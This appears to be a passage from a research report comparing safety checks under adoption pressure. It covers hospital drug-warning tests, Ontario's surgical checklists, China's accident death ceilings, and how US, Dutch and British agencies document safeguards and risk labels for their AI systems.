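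The average system caught 53.9% of the dangerous orders in 2009 and 65.6% in 2018. The catch rate rose from 69.8% to 85.6% for basic checks, such as whether a patient is allergic to the drug, and from 29.6% to 46.1% for advanced checks, which compare the order with information such as the patient's diagnosis, age or laboratory results. Even in 2018, systems warned only a third of the time when a drug was wrong for the patient's diagnosis.

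HITECH payments did not create this weakness, although it resembles the poor checking one would expect from a rushed, subsidised rollout. The 157 hospitals that took the test in 2009 had almost certainly installed their systems before the money could have influenced them, and those systems missed nearly half of the dangerous orders. The payments probably did help spread the weakness from a minority of hospitals to nearly all of them. The number of hospitals taking the test grew more than tenfold, so the 2009 and 2018 averages describe different groups. Because the hospitals were volunteers, Classen and colleagues suspected that the true national figures were worse.

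A system that catches two-thirds of dangerous orders may still be much safer than paper. The Boston result suggests this, although a leading hospital that studies its own system is not typical. A 2012 Institute of Medicine report found that electronic records had not yet brought the expected improvements in medication safety. It recommended testing software in actual use, which was common in other industries but rare in health care.

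To find the source of the problem, Co and colleagues tested Medi-Span, a commercial database that supplies the rules behind many hospitals' drug warnings. With every warning switched on, the product scored 94%. Hospitals that used it averaged 65.7% in 2018, with individual scores from 24.2% to 100%. The brand of record software accounted for about 0.1% of the variation between hospitals, after adjusting for characteristics such as size and location.

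Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, which has an interest in showing that its product works until customers change it. The 94% is also not a realistic target, because doctors who see warnings all day start to ignore them, and a hospital that switches off the trivial ones may be protecting its patients. But alert fatigue does little to justify the worst gaps. In 2018, the hospitals' systems caught only 81.2% of the orders that could have killed a patient, while Medi-Span with every warning on caught them all.

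Differences in local set-up have lasted. In one group of 16 hospitals that used the same record software and drug database, scores on the 2024 test ranged from 26% to 89%. Yet the overall trend is good, with the share of hospitals meeting Leapfrog's standard for computerised ordering rising from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025, according to TechTarget. Becker's Hospital Review's *What's driving hospitals' medication safety advances?* points out that this measures whether the systems work in simulated tests, not how many hospitals own one. Leapfrog has also raised the pass mark since the mid-2010s, from warnings on 50% of serious errors to 60%, so a hospital can still pass if its system misses 40% of them.

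### Advice that became a tick-box

In 2014, federal health officials published the SAFER guides, which recommend practices for running electronic records safely. *Adherence to recommended electronic health record safety practices* (Sittig, Salimi and colleagues, 2018) found that eight health care organisations had fully implemented 25 of the 140 recommendations, or 18%.

On average, organisations had fully implemented 63% to 94% of the practices, depending on the guide, so the 18% seems to count only practices that all eight had fully in place. PSNet's *Adherence to recommended electronic health record safety practices*, a US government summary, says that most of the practices "were not implemented", which gives the wrong impression of the typical hospital. Adherence averaged 82.1% for practices that make the technology itself safe, but only 67.3% for monitoring it afterwards.

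These gaps may have causes other than federal payments. *Bridging Global Frameworks and Local Practice*, a study of six public hospitals in Kuwait, found that they had fully implemented an average of 53% of the same recommendations. Those hospitals were outside the American scheme, so a lack of staff or skill, or the difficulty of the practices, could lead to poor adherence on its own. Six hospitals and eight organisations, in very different health systems, are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

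In 2022, Medicare began to require hospitals to attest each year whether they had assessed themselves against the guides. From 2026, hospitals must attest "Yes", according to Coronis Health's *2026 IPPS Final Rule Quality Programs*. The answer only covers whether they completed the self-assessment, so a hospital that finds half of the practices missing can truthfully answer yes.

The task still takes effort. CHIME, an association of hospital technology executives, told Medicare that hospitals had spent "millions of dollars and hours" on the attestations, and asked for two more years without penalty before members had to use the new guides. The revisers had tried to reduce the work, and *Revisions to the Safety Assurance Factors for Electronic Health Record Resilience (SAFER)* reports that they cut the number of recommended practices by 40%. The time may not be wasted, since a self-assessment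 can prompt a hospital to fix things, but Medicare cannot tell from the attestation which hospitals did.

### The effect of a bad public result

*Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* (Holmgren and Bates, 2021) uses a cutoff in Leapfrog's scoring to test whether publishing its ratings affects hospitals' later results. In 2017, hospitals that scored at least 50% were labelled "Full Demonstration of Safety Standards", while those that scored from 30% to just under 50% were labelled "Substantial Demonstration". A hospital that scored 49% is much like one that scored 51%, so if their results differ the following year, the label is the likely reason.

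Among 1,183 hospitals that took the test in both years, those just below the line improved by 8.4 percentage points more than those just above it. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 16.8 points, and a simpler model gave 4.7 points. But the effect was significant in 57 of 60 versions of the analysis.

Most of the clear improvement was in basic warnings, which a hospital can switch on fairly quickly. As far as Holmgren and Bates could tell, hospitals did not improve by giving doctors large numbers of needless alerts. They did not measure whether fewer patients were harmed. An earlier study found fewer preventable drug injuries in hospitals that scored higher, which is encouraging, but hospitals that are safer overall may do better on both.

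The strongest causal evidence in the American case concerns outside testing, not adoption pressure. No one can run a similar comparison for HITECH itself because almost every hospital adopted electronic records, leaving too few non-adopters to estimate what would have happened without the payments.

### Checklists in Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items that a team goes through before, during and after an operation. A 2009 study of hospitals that had introduced it reported that complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%. Patient Safety Solutions notes in *What's New in the Patient Safety World* that these gains came even though staff did not complete every item. Britain's National Health Service launched a national programme within weeks.

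Ontario's health ministry used public reporting to press hospitals to use surgical safety checklists. From July 2010, every hospital had to report the share of its operations in which staff used a checklist, and the ministry published the figures. All of the hospitals introduced one between June 2008 and September 2010, more than a third in April 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced its checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals.

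Reported use stayed at or above 98% after June 2010. Deaths within 30 days or in hospital fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

Ontario's results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have reduced deaths even though the change was not statistically significant. If the fall was real, it amounted to about 60 fewer deaths in three months, although surgery tends to get safer over time anyway. The results do rule out a fall of nearly half, like the one in 2009. A lower starting risk does not explain the smaller fall, because the death rate among patients admitted to hospital, who were at much higher risk, also fell only slightly, from 1.71% to 1.58%.

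One explanation is that staff did not really use the checklist. Hospitals typically named a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, to judge whether the team had completed it. In an editorial covered by The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014), Lucian Leape, a Harvard expert on medical error, doubted reports of perfect compliance. A Dutch study suggests that true rates may be much lower. At one hospital where the checklist was compulsory, staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations.

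In that hospital, the odds of death fell by 77% for patients whose checklist was complete and did not fall for the others. Urbach and colleagues warned that the two groups of patients differed, so the checklist may not explain the contrast. For example, if staff skip the form in a desperate emergency and the patient dies, the death will seem to result from the missing form.

Another explanation is that the checklist was less effective than the 2009 study implied. That study was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and staff knew researchers were watching. Hospitals that saw no improvement were also less likely to publish. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, put the two explanations into a subtitle, "Overpromised or Underdelivered?" The gap was means–ends decoupling if staff faithfully used a weak checklist,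 and policy–practice decoupling if they only reported using it. Hospital records of deaths cannot show which occurred, because they do not include what the surgical team said to one another.

Apart from the 2009 study, the checklist programmes with large effects either trained surgical teams extensively or used a set of checklists that covered the patient's whole stay. Ontario did not require formal team training before hospitals began reporting, but 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some special intervention or educational programme. The difference must therefore lie in how much support staff received or how good it was, neither of which Urbach and colleagues measured.

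The timing of adoption is evidence against blaming the ministry's pressure. Urbach and colleagues assumed that the hospitals that started earliest were the keenest, and found that they did not gain more. If publicity had turned a useful tool into a formality, the hospitals that started before the rush of April 2010 would probably have done better. But those hospitals may already have been preparing for the same reporting rule.

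### China's death ceilings

HITECH rewarded the use of software, and Ontario published figures on the use of a form. In 2004, China's government instead set targets for accident deaths, which ought to be harder to fake. Each province received "death ceilings" for different categories of accident, and its officials could be denied promotion if it exceeded one.

The Chinese government had reason to act. The economist Raymond Fisman explained in *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (American Economic Association, 2017) that officials' promotions had depended largely on economic growth, and that Chinese workers were far more likely to die at work than American or British ones. Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012, roughly what the targets required.

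*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) compared each province's reported deaths with its ceiling. In every category of accident, the totals clustered at or just below the ceiling, with far fewer just above it. Figures for the first three quarters did not show this pattern, so the adjustment came at the end of the year.

Some of that adjustment could have been real safety improvement. A governor near the limit in November might close dangerous mines until January. But accidents happen partly by chance, and one December explosion can kill thirty people, so even strenuous safety work would leave some provinces slightly over the limit. Provinces finished under it too often for chance to explain.

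Fisman said that he and Wang were claiming only that officials found "some margin on which you can fudge the numbers", not that deaths went unreported. He compared this with reports that Chicago's police had reclassified homicides as natural deaths. An agency with a ceiling on "AI incidents" would find it easier to fudge its numbers, because what counts as an AI incident is less clear than what counts as a death. Staff could record a wrongly refused benefit as a clerical error.

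Some of the decline in reported deaths may be real despite the manipulation at the ceiling. Reported deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives, and Fisman and Wang took this as a sign that incentives at different levels reinforce one another. Those cities may have become safer, but they also had more officials with a motive to understate deaths, and the reported totals are consistent with both explanations.

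### Who tested the result

These cases differ most usefully in who produced the evidence that the policy was working.

| Case | What earned money or credit | Who produced the evidence | What researchers or investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified record software | Using a certified product | An approved certifier, before installation | One large vendor allegedly built in the answers |
| Hospitals' drug warnings | A public Leapfrog rating | Hospital staff, using test cases that Leapfrog sets | Average score rose from 53.9% to 65.6% in nine years |
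| Ontario's checklists | A high published rate of use | A coordinator in each hospital | Reported use of at least 98%, no significant fall in deaths |
| China's death ceilings | Staying within the limit | Officials in the provinces under the limit | Reported deaths fell, but bunched at the limit |

Leapfrog's test is the only one of the four with clear evidence that the checking itself led organisations to improve. It is not fully independent, because hospital staff enter the orders and report the warnings themselves. But Leapfrog gives each hospital a slightly different set of test orders, so programming in a fixed set of answers would not work, and it audits some results. Holmgren and Bates also looked for the kind of bunching that Fisman and Wang found, and saw no sign that hospitals had pushed their scores just over the 50% threshold. But the threshold was new that year, so hospitals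 had had little time to learn to aim for it.

Outsiders could check the Ontario ministry's figures because the province already recorded deaths after surgery. Urbach and colleagues needed only those records and a survey of when each hospital began using the surgical checklist. China also had death counts, but they came from the officials being judged on them, so Fisman and Wang could detect manipulation but not learn the true number of deaths. Most agencies that use AI have neither kind of record, so a tool's failures would not show up in data already collected for another purpose.

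Lack of skill explains part of the American results, since hospitals found it hard, for example, to keep a patient's pregnancy status accurate enough for warnings about drugs that harm a fetus. It explains less of the improvement after a bad rating, because a rating could hardly have made a hospital's staff much more skilled within a year. The staff could probably have switched on the basic warnings all along, and the bad rating gave their managers a reason to ask them to do it.

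Classen and colleagues suggested that policymakers use the test scores in future payment schemes. That would have fixed HITECH's main defect, which was paying for software without checking how it worked after installation. But it would also tie payments to scores that hospital staff report themselves, and officials in China have shown that self-reported numbers can be manipulated. It would be safer to have someone outside the hospital enter the orders.

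Co and colleagues argue that testing after installation matters even more for AI. Conventional drug warnings follow fixed rules, yet hospitals using the same product scored anywhere from 24% to 100%. An AI system's performance also depends on local data, so it can differ between hospitals and drift as the data change. They recommend testing AI that helps with drug orders in each hospital at least once a year, and perhaps more often, because a certificate issued before installation would give little information about how the system performs two years later.

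## Risk records of United States federal agencies

United States federal agencies must publicly list their uses of AI, though they face no outside test like the one Leapfrog sets for hospitals. According to *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, this requirement began with a presidential order in December 2020, and Congress wrote it into law two years later. Each year, agencies record the purpose, stage of development and risk label of each use in an inventory. For the riskiest systems, they also report which safeguards they have put in place.

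These inventories are the best public evidence on the agencies' checks. Readers can compare the safeguards each agency reports with the rules it had to follow, across hundreds of systems, and can look back to years before the current push to adopt AI. But officials describe their own systems, and no outsider confirms their answers.

### Nine questions about safeguards

M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required them to publish their inventories by 28 January and then update them to reflect the April deadline.

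Officials must answer nine extra questions about each high-impact use that is fully deployed. Seven are multiple choice and cover testing before deployment, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe and an appeals process. For the other two, officials describe the system's potential impacts in their own words and tick the ways they consulted users and the public.

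OMB does not ask what the tests found, when staff ran them or who carried out the review. An official can truthfully answer "yes" about a trivial test, so even a complete set of answers does not show whether an assessment was substantive. Admissions are better evidence, because officials have little reason to invent them. For example, an official who enters "in progress" for a tool already in use is admitting that it went live before anyone finished checking it. A blank is ambiguous, because staff may have done the work without reporting it.

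The records omit some uses of AI. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic research. They can also report twenty kinds of routine use, such as transcribing meetings or drafting documents, once for the whole agency.

### What agencies reported for 2025

Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings analysed agencies' 2025 AI inventories in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI and labelled 445 of them, or 12.3%, as high-impact. Among the high-impact uses already deployed, more than 85% lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

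A use counted towards that 85% if at least one of its nine answers was missing, and Wirtschafter also treated a safeguard as missing if the agency had marked it "in process". That is fair, because agencies are supposed to test a system before they deploy it, but it groups systems waiting for one signature with systems nobody has examined.

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent reconstruction of OMB's data file, separates unfinished impact assessments from missing answers. Of the 445 high-impact uses, agencies reported a completed assessment for 37 and an unfinished one for 91, and gave no answer for 317. The missing answers are less serious than they look, because they include pilots and unreleased systems, which did not have to answer. Veterans Affairs (VA), for example, had deployed fewer than half of the 215 high-impact uses it listed. The unfinished assessments are the more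 serious finding, and they account for about seven in ten of the uses for which agencies gave an answer.

Three departments, Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security, account for 384 of the 445 high-impact AI uses, so government-wide averages mostly reflect those departments. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 447 uses and classified two as high-impact.

Published figures for the growth in reported AI uses disagree. Wirtschafter counted 41 agencies and a rise of 69% on 2024, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gave 56 agencies and a rise of 105%. The growth rates differ because they use different totals for 2024. Agencies had listed 1,757 uses when the government first published the 2024 inventory, according to FedScoop, and later additions brought the total to 2,133. The reason for the different agency counts is less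 clear, but the higher count may include agencies that had no individual entries because they certified only routine commercial tools or told OMB they had no AI.

Some of the growth was only a change in reporting. NASA's reported AI uses rose from 18 to 425, accounting for more than a quarter of the government's increase. Its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency had started to include research projects it had previously left out.

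The totals do not show that the 2025 orders sped up adoption. Agencies added about 1,420 entries between the 2023 and 2024 inventories, before President Trump returned to office, and about 1,480 in the following year. Office chatbots could have spread faster without this showing in the totals, though, because agencies can report them collectively. An OMB official said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

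### Uses that lost the label

Wirtschafter matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Agencies had labelled 207 of them "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", the Biden administration's terms for risky AI. In 2025 they labelled 175 of these high-impact and downgraded the other 32. They also upgraded eight uses outside the 207 to high-impact. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

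So most agencies did not use the new rules to empty the risky category, at least among the uses that can be traced. But Wirtschafter could not match 144 of the 351 risky uses in the 2024 inventory. Agencies may have retired them, renamed them or taken them off the list.

Officials downgraded four tools for every one they upgraded. One would expect that ratio if they were trying to avoid the safeguards, but also from the rules alone. M-25-21 narrowed the list of presumed risks, so even an honest official with no deadline would have downgraded some tools.

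Officials also read the new test differently. Within Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) took AI uses out of the high-impact category when their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) kept the high-impact label on uses whose output it said was not the sole basis for action. Two offices in the Justice Department gave opposite labels to what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. Such differences within one department suggest a vague rule more than pressure from the top.

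The test is hardest to apply to tools that choose what a person looks at. One of the downgraded uses helps FBI field offices triage threats. An agent may judge every threat she reads, but the tool affects which ones she reads first, and she might never reach the bottom of the queue. ICE made a similar argument about ELITE, which helps officers find people to arrest. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the agency says the system is not supposed to be a "primary basis for enforcement actions" because officers review the data and decide. That review can catch a wrong address, but it doesn't check the choice of whose file to open.

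Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, thought the term "principal basis" might confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She told FedScoop it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Agencies put 110 AI uses in a new category for those "presumed high-impact" but determined not to be, about one for every four they accepted as high-impact.

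An agency's report that it has no high-impact AI uses is not reliable either. The Small Business Administration listed none, but its inspector general told it to classify high-impact uses better, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026).

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply and compared the replies with the agencies' new inventories.

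| Agency | What it did | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the nine fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them | How it tested them |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, with its safeguards, and said it had paused or ended any that fell short | How many it had stopped |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short, leaving one high-impact use | Independent review of that use; monitoring still in progress |
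| State | Retired one of its three high-impact uses | An appeal process for the other two |
| Energy | Relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant | Safeguards no longer required |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabelled a records management system | Some safeguards for its one deployed high-impact use |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory late | Any risk labels |
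| Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update | Everything |

A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails in place, but NASA's inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. M-25-21 did not allow agencies to keep running a deployed high-impact system without completing that review unless they had a waiver. The same applies to the EPA's remaining use, for which the agency said its checks were still under way.

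Homeland Security had the strongest excuse, because a partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings rejected that excuse because the department had known about the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology added that agencies had been working on very similar requirements since March 2024.

VA's update also makes the 85% figure out of date. Agencies published the inventories behind that figure in January, more than two months before they had to comply. OMB's consolidated file seems to lack VA's new answers, because it lists each safeguard as in place for 47 uses at most, far fewer than VA's 90.

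VA had about 94 deployed high-impact uses in January and seems to have left the safeguard fields empty. Other agencies gave answers for about 127 uses. If all of those were deployed, the government had about 221 deployed high-impact uses, and at most 33 of them had full records. If VA completed all 90 of its records and the other agencies changed nothing, about 123 of 217 records would be complete, and the share with something missing would fall from over 85% to about 43%.

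The estimate is generous because it counts every answer VA entered as a finished safeguard. Still, one department could have halved the government's gap by filling in 810 fields, which is much less work than testing 90 medical and administrative tools. VA may well have tested the tools earlier. Friedler recalled that VA's 2024 entries described its risk management in more detail than the 2025 release did, so the January blanks may have reflected slow reporting rather than missing safeguards.

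### How four systems left the rules

An agency can stop applying the full safeguards to a high-impact system in four ways: by relabelling it, calling it a pilot, waiving a requirement or retiring it. Only retirement takes the system out of use. Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July 2026, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the new version with January's, so individual systems can be traced between the two.

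In January, CBP listed Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity as high-impact and had filled in its safeguard fields. In July, the agency changed the classification to "presumed high-impact but determined not" without giving a reason, and deleted the answers. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that CBP "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it." The deleted answers proved only that CBP had claimed to do the work, but travellers now have less information about what it tested than they did in January.

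Relabelling can also be correct. The Department of Energy's two relabelled uses were general office assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a tool for drafting documents does not seem to need an appeal process. The Department of Homeland Security also downgraded its use of the Consular Consolidated Database, explaining that officers use the AI as an advanced search function for visa applicants' data. That explanation is debatable because the tool uses facial recognition to detect fraud, but outsiders can assess the decision because the department gave a reason.

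ICE began operating License Plate Capture and Analysis in September 2025. In January it labelled the tool high-impact and marked every safeguard field "in-progress". By July, ICE had changed the tool's listed stage back to pilot and removed the fields. A certified pilot is exempt from the full safeguards. ICE did not say whether it had cut the tool back to a small trial, which would be a sensible response to unfinished checks, or had only changed its record.

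Hardly any agency has used a waiver, the exemption from safety checks with the strictest paperwork. In FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), reporters found about twenty agency compliance plans, most with a waiver procedure, but no agency that confirmed granting a waiver. By April 2026, the Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. But the department also classed the tool as not high-impact, in which case it needed neither the review nor the waiver.

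Waivers are rare, but their number is a poor measure of how often agencies skip safeguards. CBP relabelled its identity tool without publishing a reason, which is much easier than making the written case for a waiver.

**Retirement.** ICE had used a model called Hurricane Score since February 2019 to rate noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases proceeded, but had retired it by July. Wirtschafter guessed that the model had not helped ICE as intended. ICE also retired a tool for screening job applicants' résumés that it had launched only in January. If the deadline prompted either decision, the rule worked as OMB wanted. But ICE may have lost interest in the tools for reasons unrelated to the safeguards, and the inventory entries would look the same.

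The July update also included a move towards more checking. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and reported on its safeguards, though it marked an appeal process as not applicable.

Dates in the same update cast doubt on the development stages that agencies report. ICE listed an AI translation service for immigration interviews as deployed since June 2025, but in January it had listed the service as not yet deployed. Agencies do not have to answer questions about safeguards until a system is deployed, so the service was in use for a year without any public account of its checks, and nobody reading the inventory could have noticed the omission.

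### The records before the current push

Federal agencies' AI records were already poor. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reviewed 20 agencies' AI inventories and found comprehensive information in five. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries, and two agencies had listed systems they later decided were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and many remained open in mid-2024. Homeland Security sent GAO its 2023 inventory to show that it had fixed the gaps, but GAO found that gaps remained.

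The 2023 study that Langevin cited, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, covers an earlier period. Lawrence, Cui and Ho searched public documents in late 2022 for evidence that the government had carried out 45 requirements from two presidential orders and one law. They could verify fewer than 40%. About 88% of the agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI had not done so. Lawrence and her colleagues blamed vague mandates and a lack of expertise, committed leadership and staff.

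Many of those 45 requirements promoted AI. One of the orders told agencies to invest in research, open up data and remove barriers to AI's use. Agencies therefore neglected instructions to speed up as well as instructions to be careful, which fits a shortage of capacity better than a deliberate choice of speed over safety. The study counts only actions for which the researchers found public evidence, so agencies may have taken some of the missing actions without publishing them.

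The Biden administration gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to put safeguards in place for AI uses that affect rights or safety. According to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), published by the CIO Council, a body of federal technology chiefs, agencies had reported 227 such uses by mid-December, and 206 of them, about nine in ten, had received up to another year to comply. Agencies most often asked for more time on requirements such as independent evaluation.

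The Department of Justice was slow to document how it manages AI risk under both administrations. Its *AI Inventory* page for 2024 promised that more information, including on how the department mitigates risk, "will be forthcoming". A year later, MeriTalk reported that the FBI had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses, and that other parts of the department said their safeguards were under way.

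### Staff, secrecy or pressure

Wirtschafter interviewed 11 current and former employees of eight agencies. They described a hierarchical, risk-averse culture in which technologists succeeded when a supervisor gave them explicit room to experiment. White House directives under both Biden and Trump often gave them cover to innovate, so pressure from above might only offset excessive caution. But Wirtschafter studied what slows adoption, not why agencies leave safeguard fields blank, so the interviews cannot show whether that cover also encouraged people to skip tests.

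There is stronger evidence of thin staffing. Wirtschafter found that just under 3% of the 56,000 technical jobs the government had advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. Advertisements for AI jobs reached 318 in 2024, but agencies posted only 160 full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and March 2026. The administration's job cuts may also have removed recent AI recruits, because staff on probation are easier to dismiss.

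Those cuts make it hard to treat staffing as a separate explanation, because the same administration reduced the workforce and told it to adopt AI faster. In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department said that the department could not sustain human oversight of its AI with the staff it had left (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). OPM's argument for lighter rules in hiring depends on an official who independently reviews the AI's work, so agencies that have lost those officials cannot rely on that argument.

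Capacity does not explain the differences between agencies very well, though. Langevin expected well-resourced agencies to cope with the new rules and smaller ones to struggle, and named Homeland Security as a department with established governance, yet it reported three months late. VA had far more high-impact systems to document and reported on time. VA may have had better records, but the comparison suggests that priorities mattered as well as staff numbers.

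Justice and Homeland Security, the two departments with the most high-impact law enforcement systems, were both late. They are also under strong political pressure to produce results, particularly on immigration, which fits the idea that pressure weakens checks. But law enforcement agencies have always disclosed less than others, and a secretive agency could test its systems thoroughly and still publish nothing.

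According to FedScoop, the FBI listed 19 AI uses in the 2024 inventory and 50 in the next. Its chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, said in FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) that it had approved 139 by August 2026. An approved use may not be in operation yet, so the bureau was not necessarily hiding 89 systems. Noyes also said that a review board tests each use in various environments and that some have to go "back to the drawing board". If so, the bureau has checks that can delay a system, and its blank records understate them, though outsiders cannot confirm this from the inventory.

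The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) found that money and the difficulty of hiring technical staff were the main administrative barriers to AI at the FBI. It also warned that changing policy could create a backlog of uses awaiting approval by the bureau's AI Ethics Council. A backlog would be a sign that the council was actually reviewing uses, since automatic approvals would take little time, but there is a danger when a deadline forces the council to rush through it. If approvals rose from 50 to 139 with the same reviewers, that would be a reason to check how long each review took.

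Researchers could better estimate the effect of pressure by comparing agencies' 2024 and 2025 answers about the 175 uses that kept their risk label. This would remove the effects of new systems and changed labels. They could then compare systems in immigration enforcement, where the political push is strongest, with systems in health care at VA. The comparison would need an update from Justice, which has the second-largest share of high-impact uses and had still not posted it by August 2026.

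## Audits and registers in the Netherlands, Britain, Canada and New York City

American agencies kept poor records of their AI before the current push to adopt it, so the push cannot explain all the gaps. Other governments have applied different levels of pressure. British ministers have urged the public sector to adopt AI quickly, while the Dutch and Canadian governments have encouraged it more mildly. New York City has not asked private employers to use AI, but it requires those that use it in hiring to obtain a bias audit. If pressure were the main cause of weak checks, the checks should be noticeably better where there is less pressure.

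### What Dutch organisations told the auditors

For its 2024 report *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, the Netherlands' national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they were using, were testing or had tested in the previous five years. All 70 replied, listing 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were being tested and 141 had ended.

The auditors also asked whether each system had a documented risk assessment. Of the 287 systems in use or on trial, the organisations said that 132 had one and 81 did not, and they did not know about the other 74. So 54% had no known assessment, including about a third of the 30 systems that the organisations themselves rated as high-risk.

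These figures may overstate the problem. Several organisations said they assess a system only when they put it into use, and one said it was still using its pilot to find out what data the AI would need. The published assessment totals do not separate systems in use from trials. There were 167 trials, so all 155 systems without a known assessment could have been trials, though this is unlikely.

Organisations named about two dozen instruments they had used for assessments, from a human rights impact assessment to quick scans and, in at least one case, a business case. Privacy assessments were the most common, but even a thorough one can reveal nothing about whether a fraud model picks out the right people. Organisations did not know whether 42 of the 120 systems in use were performing as expected. Many also said that a full assessment takes a long time and that they were unsure when it was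 good enough. The Netherlands had no single government-wide instrument, so vague rules are a plausible cause here.

The auditors also saw a problem in how organisations rate risk. The EU's AI Act reserves its strict requirements for high-risk systems and adds no duties for minimal-risk ones. Organisations rated 155 of the 287 systems as minimal-risk, 60 as limited-risk and 30 as high-risk, and had no rating for 42. The English summary of the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) states that organisations have an incentive to choose a low rating. The full Dutch text is more tentative in places, and the auditors did not report finding any organisation deliberately doing so. Three organisations gave three different ratings to AI that compares fingerprints, but ratings under the Act depend on how the software is used, so all three could be right. Another organisation,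 quoted in a presentation by van Noordt (2024), had given its systems provisional ratings and expected to change some of them "when we get round to the actual classification".

Some Dutch checks were substantive enough to end projects. Organisations had ended 121 experiments, and the reasons they gave included a model's poor predictions and negative advice from the legal department. But they said that 58% of the systems they had ended performed as expected or better, so failing a test was probably not the usual reason for stopping.

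All of this is self-reported, and the auditors did not check the answers. Two years earlier, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) examined individual algorithms against a framework that the court had developed with government organisations. Nine algorithms are too few to represent the whole government, but the six failures are a reason to doubt that all 132 assessed systems in the later review were sound. The auditors also warned that switching an algorithm off has risks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

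The Dutch government's push was mild. A 2019 national plan included the ambition that government make optimal use of AI, but the organisations the auditors interviewed mostly described obstacles, such as a lack of staff, poor data and uncertain law. One complained that developers spent so much time accounting for their work that it could be paralysing. There is little sign here that officials skipped assessments to meet a target.

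The public register was even less complete, with 22 of the 433 systems, or 5%. That percentage is somewhat unfair, because the total includes trials and abandoned projects, and registration was not yet compulsory for most systems. Even if all 22 were in use, the register would have covered only 18% of the systems in use. Dutch policy was to register every AI system with a significant impact by the end of 2025. According to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025), the cabinet conceded in August that progress was still insufficient and that oversight of high-risk uses suffered as a result.

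### British records under a British push

Britain's equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which a public body describes an algorithmic tool, how it affects decisions, who oversees it and what its risks are. The government introduced the template in November 2021 and announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it. The standard applies to tools that significantly influence public decisions or deal directly with the public. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows officials to withhold information that would, for example, prejudice law enforcement or help people game a process.

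Few bodies had used the transparency standard voluntarily. The National Audit Office surveyed government bodies for its *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (March 2024). Of the 87 that answered, 37% had deployed AI, in 74 uses altogether, and 70% were piloting or planning it. Computer Weekly reported that only eight of 32 bodies told the auditors they always or usually complied with the standard, and that seven records had been made public. Some of the 74 uses would have fallen outside the standard, but that can hardly explain the gap between 74 uses and seven records.

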